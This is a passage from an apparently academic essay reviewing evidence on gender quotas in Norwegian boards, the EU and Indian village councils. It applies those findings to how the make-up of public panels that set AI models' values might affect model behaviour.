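Companies had to comply just as the financial crisis began, so the effects of the quota and the crisis are hard to separate. Eckbo and colleagues compared public companies with large private ones in Norway up to 2013 and found that the public companies' profits were lower only in 2008. They think the crisis probably hit the two groups differently. Miller answered that this pattern also fits the layoffs result, since a company that keeps its staff through a recession has higher costs at first and benefits when business recovers. Profits alone can't show which explanation is right, and Eckbo and colleagues did not re-test layoffs. Matsa and Miller checked the 2001 recession,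 before the quota, and found no such difference between listed Norwegian companies and the rest.

If the result is right, directors' values can matter even when everyone accepts profit as the goal. Layoffs save wages now but may hurt morale and cost more later in recruitment and training, so two directors who both want profit can disagree about them. In a survey of Swedish directors that Matsa and Miller cite, women cared more about other people's welfare and less about power than their male colleagues did.

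Two women on a board of five need a third vote for a majority. In larger Norwegian companies, employees also elect up to a third of the directors. If a board has five shareholder-elected directors, two of them women, and two employee representatives, the women and the employee representatives together have four of the seven votes. Eckbo and colleagues mention that such coalitions are possible, but neither study observed how directors voted.

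### Little change for other women

Bertrand and colleagues tested whether women directors help women further down the company. They compared companies that had few women on their boards in 2003, and so had to change most, with companies that had more. They found no reliable increase in women's share of employees or in the share of female employees who were among the company's high earners. If anything, raising women's share of the board from 5% to 40% reduced the proportion of female employees in the company's top quarter of earners by about 2 percentage points. The estimates for the five best-paid jobs are too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile gain.

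Many companies had stopped being public limited companies by then, which could have distorted the comparison. Of the 581 public limited companies in 2003, 380 were still in business in 2008, but only 186 of those still had that status. Bertrand and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the companies that had left, and again found no reliable gain.

They also found that companies with fewer women directors in 2003 were more likely to have left, which suggests that some were avoiding the quota. Eckbo and colleagues disagree. They found that listed companies left only through takeovers or bankruptcy, and that, after accounting for differences between years, a shortage of women directors did not predict conversion among unlisted companies.

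Highly qualified women who did not join a board saw no clear benefit either, and the share of women choosing business degrees did not rise. The gender earnings gap among recent business graduates narrowed somewhat after the reform, but so did the gap among science graduates, whom the quota was much less likely to affect.

In 2013 researchers surveyed students at Norway's leading business school, and 763 of about 3,500 replied. About 70% of the women thought the quota would improve their chances of a top executive job, but fewer than 10% said it had made them more eager to get a business degree, and almost none had changed their plans for marriage or children. A few hundred board seats may be too remote a prospect to affect such plans for women who expect children to slow their careers.

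### Italy, Sweden and California

Studies of other countries have not found a consistent effect on companies. According to Bertrand and colleagues' summary, *Do Board Gender Quotas Matter?* found that after Italy introduced its quota, boards became better educated and share prices rose, but there was no overall effect on company performance. In Sweden, Hinnerich and Jansson found that the threat of a quota brought more women onto boards, and that performance improved at the same companies. But another study that Bertrand and colleagues cite found that quotas harmed performance in France.

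The Italian evidence on how quotas affect women lower in the company is little more encouraging than the Norwegian. Maida and Weber (2019), in *Female leadership and the gender gap within firms*, endorse the view that governments may need to shift their attention from quotas at the top to how couples divide careers and family work.

California passed the first such law in the United States in 2018. It required listed companies based in the state to have at least one woman on the board by the end of 2019, and boards with six or more members to have three by the end of 2021. The Cato Institute's *Do Board Gender Quotas Affect Firm Value?* uses the announcement of the law to study its effect on share prices. As in Norway, the announcement reached all the affected companies at once, so any such study has to allow for shares that move together. In May 2022 a Los Angeles court struck down the law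 for violating the state constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

### The European Union's deadline

The European Union's directive is more flexible than Norway's rule. It applies to large listed companies and set a deadline of 30 June 2026. According to the law firm Garrigues (2026), each member state may require the under-represented sex to hold either 33% of all board seats or 40% of non-executive seats, whose holders supervise the company without running it.

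Governments had until the end of 2024 to write the directive into national law, but many were late. Shortly before the companies' own deadline, Melis counted 18 of the 27 member states with rules in place (*Women at the top, two thirds of countries in compliance*). Poland's law took effect only on 18 August 2026. Before the deadline, about one in ten of the Polish companies covered met the requirements, according to Poland Insight's *EU Directive Pushes for More Women on Corporate Boards*.

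Women already held 34% of board seats across the EU on average, according to EUbusiness, but some countries were making little progress. A company that misses the target may not be breaking the law. In Luxembourg, for example, companies must take measures aimed at reaching 33%, according to Dechert's *The Clock Is Ticking on Gender Representation for Luxembourg-Listed Company Boards* (2026). The directive also requires companies to choose directors using clear and gender-neutral criteria. Slaughter and May's *The EU's Gender Balance Directive* lists fines and the annulment of a contested appointment among the possible penalties, both much milder than dissolution.

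The choice between the two targets affects how much power women gain. If a company has five executive and five non-executive directors, it can meet the 40% target with two women, both non-executives. Women would then hold only a fifth of the board's seats and none of the executive ones.

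## Effects on voters, girls and trust in decisions

Officeholders may affect people who never attend a meeting, whatever the council or board decides. Mansbridge expected that having members of a disadvantaged group in office would show that the group can rule, and would lead the group to see the state as more legitimate. Evidence from Indian villages bears on the first idea, and survey experiments in the United States and Britain bear on the second.

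### The same speech in a man's and a woman's voice

Voters may pass over a woman because they dislike being led by women or because they doubt that she would do the job well. A quota lets them see how women govern, which might settle their doubts even if they still dislike being led by women.

In *Powerful Women*, Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2008) tried to measure the two separately. In 2006 and 2007 they surveyed about 13,500 adults in 495 villages in Birbhum, the West Bengal district where Chattopadhyay and Duflo had counted wells. By then the district had held two elections with reserved presidencies. Of its 165 councils, 74 had never had a reserved presidency, 71 had one for a single term and 20 had one for both terms.

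Each villager heard a recording based on a speech from a real village meeting. In it, a council president answers a complaint about a broken well by asking villagers to contribute money and labour to small repairs. All six recordings used the same words, but three had a man's voice and three a woman's. Villagers also heard a short story about a president, of the same sex as the speaker, who could afford either drinking water or irrigation. They then rated how effective the president was.

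In councils that had never had a reserved presidency, men rated the woman 0.055 standard deviations below the man (standard error 0.027). Where women had held a reserved presidency, the gap moved by 0.096 standard deviations in the woman's favour, leaving her slightly but not clearly ahead. This change appeared after a single term and outlasted the president's time in office. However, the original bias was small and only just statistically significant.

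Dislike of women leaders did not fade in the same way. When villagers rated their feelings about male and female leaders in general from 1 to 10, men in never-reserved councils rated male leaders 1.44 points higher and women rated them 0.56 points higher. Among men, the gap was 0.22 points wider in councils that had been reserved. It widened most in councils with only one reserved term, so some men may have resented the rule at first and then got used to it.

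The researchers also used implicit association tests, which measure how quickly people sort words or pictures. A villager might first sort men's names and leadership words to one side of a screen and women's names and domestic words to the other, then repeat the task with the pairings swapped. Someone who is faster with the first pairing presumably associates leadership with men. The tests used sounds and pictures, so villagers didn't need to read. The domestic activities were ones that both sexes do, such as eating puffed rice, and the leadership words included "taking bribes".

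Under councils that had never been reserved for women, both sexes associated leadership with men. This association was weaker among men who had lived under a woman president. In other tests, which paired men and women with good and bad words, each sex favoured its own, and reservation made no difference to this preference.

None of these measures separates belief from dislike perfectly, since a man who dislikes women leaders might rate a woman's speech lower to punish her. But dislike alone would make it hard to explain why men's ratings of the speech improved while their stated dislike did not fall.

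Women's ratings of the speech hardly changed, perhaps because fewer women than men followed council politics. In councils that had never been reserved, 67% of men and 33% of women knew their president's name, and 34% of men and 7% of women had been to a village meeting.

### Why one term was not enough

The first women presidents gained little from this change of mind. Men rated presidents in councils reserved for the first time 0.2 standard deviations lower than presidents in never-reserved councils, even though these women had provided at least as many public goods, with less bribery. The gap had disappeared in councils reserved for a second time.

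Inexperience probably doesn't explain the first women's lower ratings, because new presidents in never-reserved councils got no worse ratings than experienced ones. Beaman and colleagues suggest that villagers judge the first woman by their old expectations and stick to that judgement, so only her successor benefits from what they have learned. The researchers can't fully rule out that the second group of women was better at the job.

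Their model of voting shows how such learning could matter even if voters never thought women worse on average. Suppose a president's value to a voter is the square root of the number of projects completed, so each extra project adds a little less. A man will certainly complete 9 projects, which gives him a value of 3. The voter has seen few women govern and thinks a woman is equally likely to complete 4 or 14. Her average is also 9, but her expected value is only 2.87, because completing 5 fewer projects lowers her value by more than completing 5 extra raises it. After watching women govern, the voter might think 8 and 10 projects equally likely, which raises her expected value to almost 3.

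A voter who would give up 0.1 to have a man in charge will still choose the man. Better information therefore helps women only where voters' dislike of having a woman in charge is weak or the woman is the stronger candidate.

Among women in seats reserved for the first time, 34% said their sex had created problems for them in the job, compared with 10% of women in seats reserved for the second time. The women in first-time reserved seats were also less satisfied with their lives than presidents in open seats, and more of them planned not to stand again.

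The elections of May 2008 followed the same pattern. Women won 4.8% of open ward seats in councils that had never had a reserved presidency, about the same share where there had been one reserved term, and 10.1% where there had been two. J-PAL's *Perceptions of Female Leaders in India* reports that women won about 10% of open presidencies after no reservations, 13% after one and 17% after two. Women may have become more eager to stand, or parties more willing to nominate them.

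### Girls' ambitions and schooling

Four of the same researchers also surveyed adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents in these villages, collecting 8,453 surveys (Beaman, Duflo and colleagues, 2012, *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls*). Where a woman had been president for two terms, the gap between parents' ambitions for sons and for daughters was 20% smaller than in never-reserved villages. The gap between boys' and girls' ambitions for themselves was 32% smaller.

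Girls' schooling and housework also changed. Where the council presidency had never been reserved for a woman, boys were 6% more likely than girls to attend school and 4% more likely to be able to read and write, according to J-PAL. After two terms under women, these gaps had closed. Girls in villages that had never had a woman president spent 79 more minutes a day than boys on household chores, and MIT News reports that two terms cut this difference by 18 minutes.

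Beaman, Duflo and colleagues think women presidents served as role models. They found no change in young women's job opportunities, so parents don't seem to have been responding to better prospects of paid work. But better services might also have helped. Women presidents in Birbhum had built extra wells, and girls who spend less time fetching water have more time for school.

The timing of the gains gives some support to the role-model explanation. Public works increased most clearly in councils reserved for the first time, whereas the gains for girls are reported for councils reserved twice. This is not decisive, since wells from the first term would still be in use during the second. The change in ambitions is better evidence, because a nearby well could easily save a girl 18 minutes a day but does less to explain why her parents would want more for her. Services may therefore explain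 part of the change in chores, and perhaps in schooling, without explaining the change in ambitions.

### Do women keep winning after the quota ends?

If voters and parties learn from seeing women in office, women should win more often in seats that used to be reserved for them. Because reservations rotate between seats, researchers can test this by comparing open seats that were reserved at the last election with open seats that were not.

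The best-known evidence comes from Mumbai's city council. Bhavnani (2009), in *Do Electoral Quotas Work after They Are Withdrawn?*, found that a woman was about five times as likely to win an unreserved seat if it had been reserved for women at the previous election. The Siasat Daily's *Women win more than quotas* reports that women won 21.6% of formerly reserved seats in 2002 and 3.7% of the others. About 73% of the formerly reserved seats had at least one woman candidate, compared with 36% of the others. The quota seems to have brought in women who could win without it, and parties seem to have learned from it that women can win, although Bhavnani calls the evidence on these mechanisms tentative.

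Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood ran a far larger test in villages, with data on more than 25,000 councils over four elections. In Rajasthan, an earlier reservation either had no effect on women's chances of winning an open presidency or reduced them. In Uttar Pradesh, it raised them by 1 to 4 percentage points, from a base of 15 to 19%. Two reserved terms in Uttar Pradesh added nothing beyond the separate effects of each, unlike in Birbhum.

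| Open seats | Women's success without earlier reservation | After one reserved term | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbai city council, 2002 | 3.7% | 21.6% | Not studied |
| Jharkhand village presidents, 2015 | 3.3% | 17% | Not studied |
| West Bengal village presidents, 2008 | About 10% | About 13% (not a significant rise) | About 17% |
| Uttar Pradesh village presidents | 15–19% | 1 to 4 points higher | No extra gain from repetition |
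| Rajasthan village presidents | Not given here | No change or lower | No sign of a build-up |

Male proxies may explain the poor results in Rajasthan, where most calls to women presidents reached a male relative. Villagers can't learn how well a woman governs if they deal only with her husband, and she gains neither experience nor a following. But the calls covered only presidents elected in Rajasthan in 2020, so they don't show that proxies kept the effect small in Uttar Pradesh or after earlier elections. Village elections in these two states also differ from Mumbai's because they are officially non-partisan, so there are no party leaders to learn from a woman's victory.

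Women in rural Jharkhand gained almost as much as women in Mumbai, so village life alone can't be the reason. Motghare (2022), in *Contemporaneous and Lasting effects of Electoral Gender Quotas*, found that women won 17% of open presidencies in 2015 where the seat had been reserved in 2010, and 3.3% elsewhere. Much of the gain may have gone to sitting presidents who won again. Among women who were not incumbents, the figures were 5% and 2.5%, and this difference was no longer statistically significant after further adjustments. A quota can therefore launch individual women's careers without making voters much more willing to elect other women.

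An earlier reservation had no lasting effect among ordinary council members in Jharkhand, where women already won 11.3% of open seats. Motghare suggests that a quota has the most effect where women otherwise almost never win. The contrast between Mumbai and Uttar Pradesh fits this idea, but the two places differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

Quotas for the scheduled castes seem to have even less lasting effect. Bhavnani (2016), in *Do the Effects of Temporary Ethnic Group Quotas Persist?*, studied state assembly seats that lost their reserved status when officials redrew constituencies in 1974 and 2008. Officials must reserve whole seats, so a district entitled to 2.4 of them might get 2 or 3, depending on the fractions in the state's other districts. Bhavnani used this rounding to compare otherwise similar districts and found that past reservation did not help scheduled-caste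 candidates win in either the short or the long run. One reason is that those who had held the seats did not stand again, perhaps because they had performed poorly or because parties refused to nominate them.

### Reporting crimes and taking part

Women in office might also make other women more willing to approach the state. In *The Power of Political Voice*, Iyer, Mani and colleagues (2012) compared Indian states that introduced reservations for women in local government at different dates. After the reservations, recorded crimes against women rose by 46%, while recorded crimes against men and crimes not specific to either sex did not rise.

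The increase may be good news if it means that more victims are reporting crimes. Suppose that 1,000 women in a district are assaulted each year and 100 of them go to the police. If another 50 come forward, recorded assaults rise by half although no more women have been assaulted. Iyer and colleagues concluded that greater reporting explains most of the increase. The figures for other crimes partly support this conclusion, since they make a general rise in crime or a general improvement in police record-keeping unlikely. But they can't rule out a violent reaction against women, which would also appear only in crimes against women. Such a reaction is a real possibility, given the link that Anukriti and colleagues found between women legislators and abuse by husbands.

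Iyer and colleagues also found that having many women as ordinary council members affected recorded crime more than having women in higher leadership posts. A woman who wants help may find it easier to approach a councillor who lives nearby than the head of a district council.

A quota in Lesotho seems to have made some women less engaged in politics. Lesotho reserved a random selection of local council seats for women in 2005, and *Women's Political Engagement Under Quota-Mandated Female Representation* (Clayton 2015) uses this to compare citizens in reserved and open constituencies. Women in reserved constituencies were no more engaged in local politics than other women, and on several measures they were less engaged. Differences in the councillors' qualifications did not explain this. Clayton attributes it to resentment of the quota's design, which barred men from standing in only some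 constituencies.

Similarly, men in Birbhum expressed more dislike of women leaders after a term in which the village presidency was reserved for a woman. But more women came to village meetings there when the presidency was reserved, so resentment of a quota does not necessarily keep women from attending.

### When a balanced committee seems fairer

*All Male Panels?* (Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo 2019) tested whether Americans judge a decision differently when women have helped to make it. Participants read about a committee, either all male or half female, that had made a decision about penalties for sexual harassment. They thought the process was fairer, and trusted the committee more, when half of its members were women. Women's presence improved participants' views of the decision itself most when the committee had gone against women's interests, for example by weakening the penalties.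 This effect appeared to be larger among men, who tend to have less settled views on women's rights.

Most people want tough penalties for harassment, so the experiment offers little evidence on issues that divide women. A 2023 survey experiment in Britain tested three such issues on more than 10,000 people: a compulsory waiting period before an abortion, more state support for child care, and extra sick leave for women during their periods. Women supported the sick leave much more than men did, but 42% of women still opposed it. Participants read about a parliamentary committee of mostly men, mostly women or equal numbers of each, then rated the fairness of its decisions from 1 to 10. The table shows how much the ratings for the other two committees differed from those for a mostly male one that made the same decision.

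| Decision | Equal numbers | Mostly women |
|---|---|---|
| Reject an abortion waiting period | +0.85 | +0.81 |
| Introduce an abortion waiting period | +1.08 | +1.02 |
| Expand child care | +0.38 | No clear change |
| Refuse to expand child care | +0.65 | Higher |
| Introduce menstrual leave | +0.55 | −0.41 |
| Refuse menstrual leave | +1.16 | +1.25 |

Participants saw every decision as fairer when the committee had equal numbers of women and men. A mostly female committee did as well as a balanced one on abortion but lost support when it introduced menstrual leave, the policy participants were most likely to see as benefiting one group. Much of the loss came from people who already opposed the leave, who gave ratings 0.94 points lower when the committee was mostly female than when it was mostly male. They may have thought the women were rewarding themselves. Participants' own sex made little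 difference once the researchers accounted for participants' initial views.

The committee's make-up changed people's opinion of the policies much less than their opinion of the process. Agreement with a decision to reject the abortion waiting period rose by 0.35 points when the committee had equal numbers of women and men, and by 0.45 points when it was mostly women.

Participants were reacting to a few lines about an imaginary committee, and nobody knows how long their reactions would last in a real dispute with parties and newspapers on both sides. They also did not learn what the women on the committee said or how they voted. A government could therefore make an unwelcome decision look fairer by appointing women to a committee and then ignoring them, at least until the public found out.

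## What the evidence predicts for panels that set AI values

AI companies have begun to ask members of the public how chatbots should behave. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to write from a huge collection of text. The company then fine-tunes the model, training it further to shape its behaviour, using people's ratings of its answers, a set of written principles, or both. An AI value-setting panel is a group that an organiser convenes to say what values, rules or priorities a model should follow. How much the panel's membership matters depends largely on what the organiser does with the panel's views.

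### What power real panels have had

Of these panels, the one described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) came closest to writing a model's rules. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public input into AI. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match it by race. The organisers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and, after 30 votes, could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates and any that were offensive, unclear or irrelevant.

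To choose among these statements, the researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 90% of one group and 70% of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, below the effective cut-off of 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each to pass, so the larger group could not simply outvote the smaller.

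But people in an opinion group vote alike and may still differ in sex, race or disability. If disabled people make up 10% of each of two opinion groups and all reject a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement still scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and is included. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, and this example supports that description.

The researchers merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and trained two experimental models that differed only in their principles. About half the ideas in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test of social stereotypes, and did as well as the other model at language and mathematics.

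OpenAI has kept more control. In 2023 it gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, without promising to follow the results. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later project on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, in 19 countries, and asked them to rank four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts it had chosen. Researchers and an AI model turned disagreements with the Spec into proposed changes. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, and OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants.

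The same people wrote and rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 of these criteria in *CoVal* as a tool for examining models, not as rules for models to follow. Their condensed version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and they acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

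Meta has run community forums since 2022. It sets the agenda, while Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and polling firms recruit a representative sample from each country. Participants study the topic, question experts and take turns speaking in groups of 8 to 10 on a platform with an AI moderator. They answer surveys before and after the discussions instead of voting as a group, and Meta's teams decide what to do with the results. Meta says one forum directly influenced its decision to offer automatic speech detection in public virtual worlds.

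Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, Cohere and DoorDash have since taken part in a forum alongside Meta. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports on 503 people in the United States and India who discussed AI systems that act on a user's behalf. Participants were wary of using these systems for risky medical or financial tasks, but less so if users had to give final approval. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced another forum for 2026 with more companies.

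### Do different raters produce different models?

None of these organisers varied the membership at random, so their panels can't show whether different members would have produced a different model. Studies of the people who rate AI systems' answers come closer to testing this.

*Jury Learning* (2022), an early study by Gordon, Patel and colleagues, concerned software that decides which online comments are toxic. The researchers built a system that predicts how each person in a dataset would rate a new comment, and asked online moderators to choose the race, sex and politics of a simulated 12-person jury. The 16 juries the researchers analysed had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-white members. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of a standard program's decisions, especially on comments that raters disagreed about.

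That figure may overstate the effect of composition, because the new system differed from the standard one in other ways. The new system predicted ratings better even when the mix of raters stayed the same. Running two different juries through the same system would have tested composition more directly.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied how a small group's choice of model affects everyone else. They had 1,500 people from 75 countries rate answers from 21 models, then used the American and British participants to simulate panels that each chose a favourite. Panels of 10 were more likely than panels of 100 to pick a model that the population liked less. Panels drawn from only one group tended to leave outsiders worse off. In the American data, a panel of 100 white people chose better for the average person than a representative panel of 100 did,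 but worse for people who weren't white. No model was the favourite more than 45% of the time, even when participants compared it with only three others.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, went further and trained models on different groups' ratings. They asked 1,095 Americans and Germans to rate answers to prompts about gender, then fine-tuned seven models on equal amounts of data from each group. The table compares the effect of who rated the answers with the effects of two technical choices.

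| Change in the training data | Effect on the models' toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | −0.035 |
| A five-point scale instead of agree or disagree | −0.044 |
| Every rating kept instead of a majority vote | −0.084 |

How the researchers combined ratings therefore mattered more than twice as much as whether women or men supplied them. Majority voting leaves less data to train on, but that probably doesn't fully explain why it did worse, since averaging also reduces each answer to one rating and worked almost as well as keeping them all. However, the study measured toxicity as scored by another AI model, and a less toxic model doesn't necessarily represent its raters better.

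Political differences can have larger effects. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) used survey answers to simulate feedback from two audiences, one 90% Democratic and the other 90% Republican. After being trained on this feedback, pairs of models that began as identical copies gave different answers to 12 to 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree. Some of this was probably random variation in training, but the average difference followed party lines in every run. In a trial with one small model, drawing both copies' feedback from the whole population cut disagreement from 31.9% to 3.8%. Adding a few Republicans to a large mixed pool would presumably change a model much less than using a separate Republican pool.

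Giving groups equal input also does not guarantee that they benefit equally. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) fine-tuned models on different groups' answers, using the same amount of data for each. Each model matched its group's views better after training, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened. The improvement was about three times as large for women as for men.

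### When demographics explain little

In other studies, knowing a rater's group does little to predict their ratings. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a model to predict how 2,614 people had judged texts in five tasks, such as rating politeness or the safety of a chatbot's conversation. Including age, gender, race and education hardly improved predictions for people whose ratings were not in the training data. When the training data did include a person's other ratings, identifying that person helped far more. Similarly, Gordon and colleagues had found that information about groups accounted for only about a third of their system's improvement over the standard one.

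*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined which tweets people label as sexist. Differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels. The rater's gender had no significant effect, but raters from Africa were much less likely than others to label a tweet sexist. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people chose between possible actions in everyday situations, and their choices were consistent across demographic groups.

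The question isn't settled. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) uses the same data on toxic comments as an earlier study by Orlikowski but reaches the opposite conclusion. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) examines reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Their match with people's opinions varied more between reward models than between demographic groups, but some groups' opinions consistently scored higher than others'.

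These results conflict less than they seem to, because predicting an individual's rating is harder than comparing group averages. Suppose women rate offensive comments 0.1 points higher than men on a five-point scale, while individuals of either sex typically differ from their group's average by 1 point. Sex then explains only about a quarter of 1% of the variation in ratings, but a survey of several thousand people would still detect the difference. On a panel of ten, chance differences in who joined would typically move the panel's average rating by about 0.3 points, three times the difference between the sexes. The choice of individual women for a small panel may therefore affect its ratings more than the number of women on it.

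Averages over thousands of texts can also hide a large difference between groups of raters on a few texts. Orlikowski and colleagues note that effects seem strongest when a text concerns the rater's own group, for example when gay raters judge homophobic comments.

### Two new members on a panel of ten

Suppose a panel must say how many borderline jokes about disability a model should be willing to write, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of them). Ten members want 0.60. Two disabled people who want 0.20 join them, and the panel's average falls to

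(10 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.20) ÷ 12 = 0.53

The developer's default is 0.60, and it gives the panel's view a weight of 0.3, much like the weight α for village presidents. The final rule is then

0.3 × 0.53 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.58

The model writes 58 of every 100 such jokes instead of 60. By the 2.8-standard-error rule used earlier, a researcher would need to test each version of the model on more than 9,000 jokes to detect that difference reliably.

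If the panel votes by majority on cutting the figure to 0.40, the newcomers lose ten to two. A veto helps them only if failing to agree is worse for the others than for them. If the recommendation stays at 0.60 without agreement, the other ten can refuse to change it. But if the panel must recommend a ban when it can't agree, the newcomers will accept anything up to 0.40, because that is no further from their preferred 0.20 than a ban is, and the others will prefer 0.40 to a ban.

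| Panel's method | Recommendation | Final rule at a weight of 0.3 | Final rule if the panel decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Majority vote on a cut to 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Veto, with 0.60 if nobody agrees | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Veto, with a ban if nobody agrees | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The newcomers could achieve more by persuading other members than through their own votes. If they convince the other ten to come down to 0.50, the average falls from 0.53 to 0.45. But the final rule moves only to about 0.56 as long as the developer keeps most of the weight.

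### Which findings carry over

Panel members are selected most like people in a jury pool. Both groups are chosen almost at random and usually serve once, and no husband or party boss has put them there, so few should be proxies for someone else. The comparison is imperfect because courts can compel people to attend, while survey companies rely on people who sign up. Requiring members to read English or to have heard of generative AI also excludes people whose views may be unusual.

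Village assemblies in India, where officials make the decisions, are a better guide than village councils to what an advisory panel can achieve. Like the women in the Tamil Nadu project, members of OpenAI's or Meta's panels could voice their views without getting more of a response. Collective Constitutional AI fits this comparison less well, because a voting score determined which statements the researchers used.

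Evidence from American appeals courts suggests that a new member's views are most likely to differ on questions about the member's own group. The ratings evidence suggests the same, so this finding probably applies to panels that set AI values. However, a panel member may lack the professional standing that perhaps helped women judges persuade their colleagues.

The best evidence on how representation affects agendas comes from legislatures, but cases such as the Confederate flag patent are relevant to panels only if members can raise issues for the others to consider. In OpenAI's project, participants could write their own criteria, but nobody else saw them, so a participant who spotted a harm couldn't alert anyone.

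The answers people are offered can also limit what they can express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the models' answers did. If all four answers on a screen are alike, panel members can't show what they want by choosing among them, however well the panel was selected.

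In five-person discussion groups, requiring unanimity drew lone women into the conversation. That finding is relevant only to panels that decide together. Participants in Meta's forums answer privately, so no member can block a decision.

Mock juries are closer to panels in the size of each discussion, and a lone dissenter may stay quiet on a panel too. If a minority makes up 5% of the population and organisers form groups of ten at random, about 60% of the groups will have no member of that minority and only 9% will have two or more. A forum of 1,000 people can therefore be representative while most of its participants never hear from that minority. Placing members of the minority in pairs would help them speak up, but even more groups would then have none.

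After a panel finishes, the people who turn its views into training have discretion, much like the powerful secretaries of India's village councils. In Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues limited their own discretion by using a score and publishing their data. But training can also fail because the model may not follow its principles, a problem with no close equivalent in a village. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether their model followed its principles, and they left the model to settle conflicts between them.

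Panel members could also be more outspoken than legislators because they don't face re-election and no party tells them how to vote. Unlike a scheduled-caste legislator elected by voters of all castes, they don't need other groups' votes to win a seat. But members who serve once have little time to learn the job or find allies, and they can't punish a company that ignores them. They may therefore find it easier to speak for a group than to get a proposal carried out.

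### Spotting harms and counting preferences

Supporters of including affected groups expect those groups to notice harms that developers miss. Huang and colleagues cite research that supports this, and their own results offer an example. The public's principles included adapting to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's list did not specifically mention, and bias on that subject fell comparatively sharply. But the organisers had not reserved any seats for disabled people, so this result is better evidence for letting a broad public write its own proposals than for reserving seats.

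Others would rather survey more people or combine their answers better. The large panels in the PRISM simulations usually chose better than the small ones, and Ali and colleagues found that the method of combining ratings mattered more than the raters' sex. For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and fewer than a quarter of people asked for any other single value. By truthfulness, some meant cited sources, others expert opinion and others a willingness to voice unpopular views, and twelve people can't represent that range.

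Mansbridge distinguishes deliberation from aggregation, which means counting preferences. Surveys are better for aggregation, and direct evidence about AI supports this. The case for small panels is that only one person needs to notice a harm, but most of the evidence for that comes from legislatures and courts. It would make sense for a panel that includes the affected groups to write the questions for a large survey. The organisers should then report results for each group, since a choice that suits the average person can leave a minority worse off.

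### Predictions that could fail

Organisers could test most of the following predictions by randomly varying who sits in each discussion group.

1. Adding two women to a group of ten will change its recommendations at least twice as much on sexual harassment as on subjects that don't particularly concern women. The prediction fails if the two effects are about the same size.
2. Where a company keeps the final decision, its rules will change less than half as much as the panels' recommendations do. To test this, a company could randomly assign questions to panels with different members and compare their recommendations with the rules it adopts. If the rules move as far as the recommendations, the prediction is wrong.
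3. New members will have at least twice as much effect when they can put their own proposals to the group as when they choose from the organiser's list. An equal effect would count against the importance of agenda control.
4. Fixed speaking turns will give outnumbered members close to an equal share of the conversation, but groups will still adopt fewer proposals from each of them than from each of the others. The prediction fails if the gap in adopted proposals closes too.
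5. On most subjects, replacing a majority vote with an average will change a model's behaviour more than replacing half of the male raters with women. Ali and colleagues' results point this way for toxicity, but the opposite result on most other subjects would refute it.
6. Other members will change their private answers as soon as they see who is in their group, before anyone has spoken. This is the least certain prediction, because it relies mainly on a single experiment with 29 mock juries. It fails if their answers change only after the discussion, or not at all.
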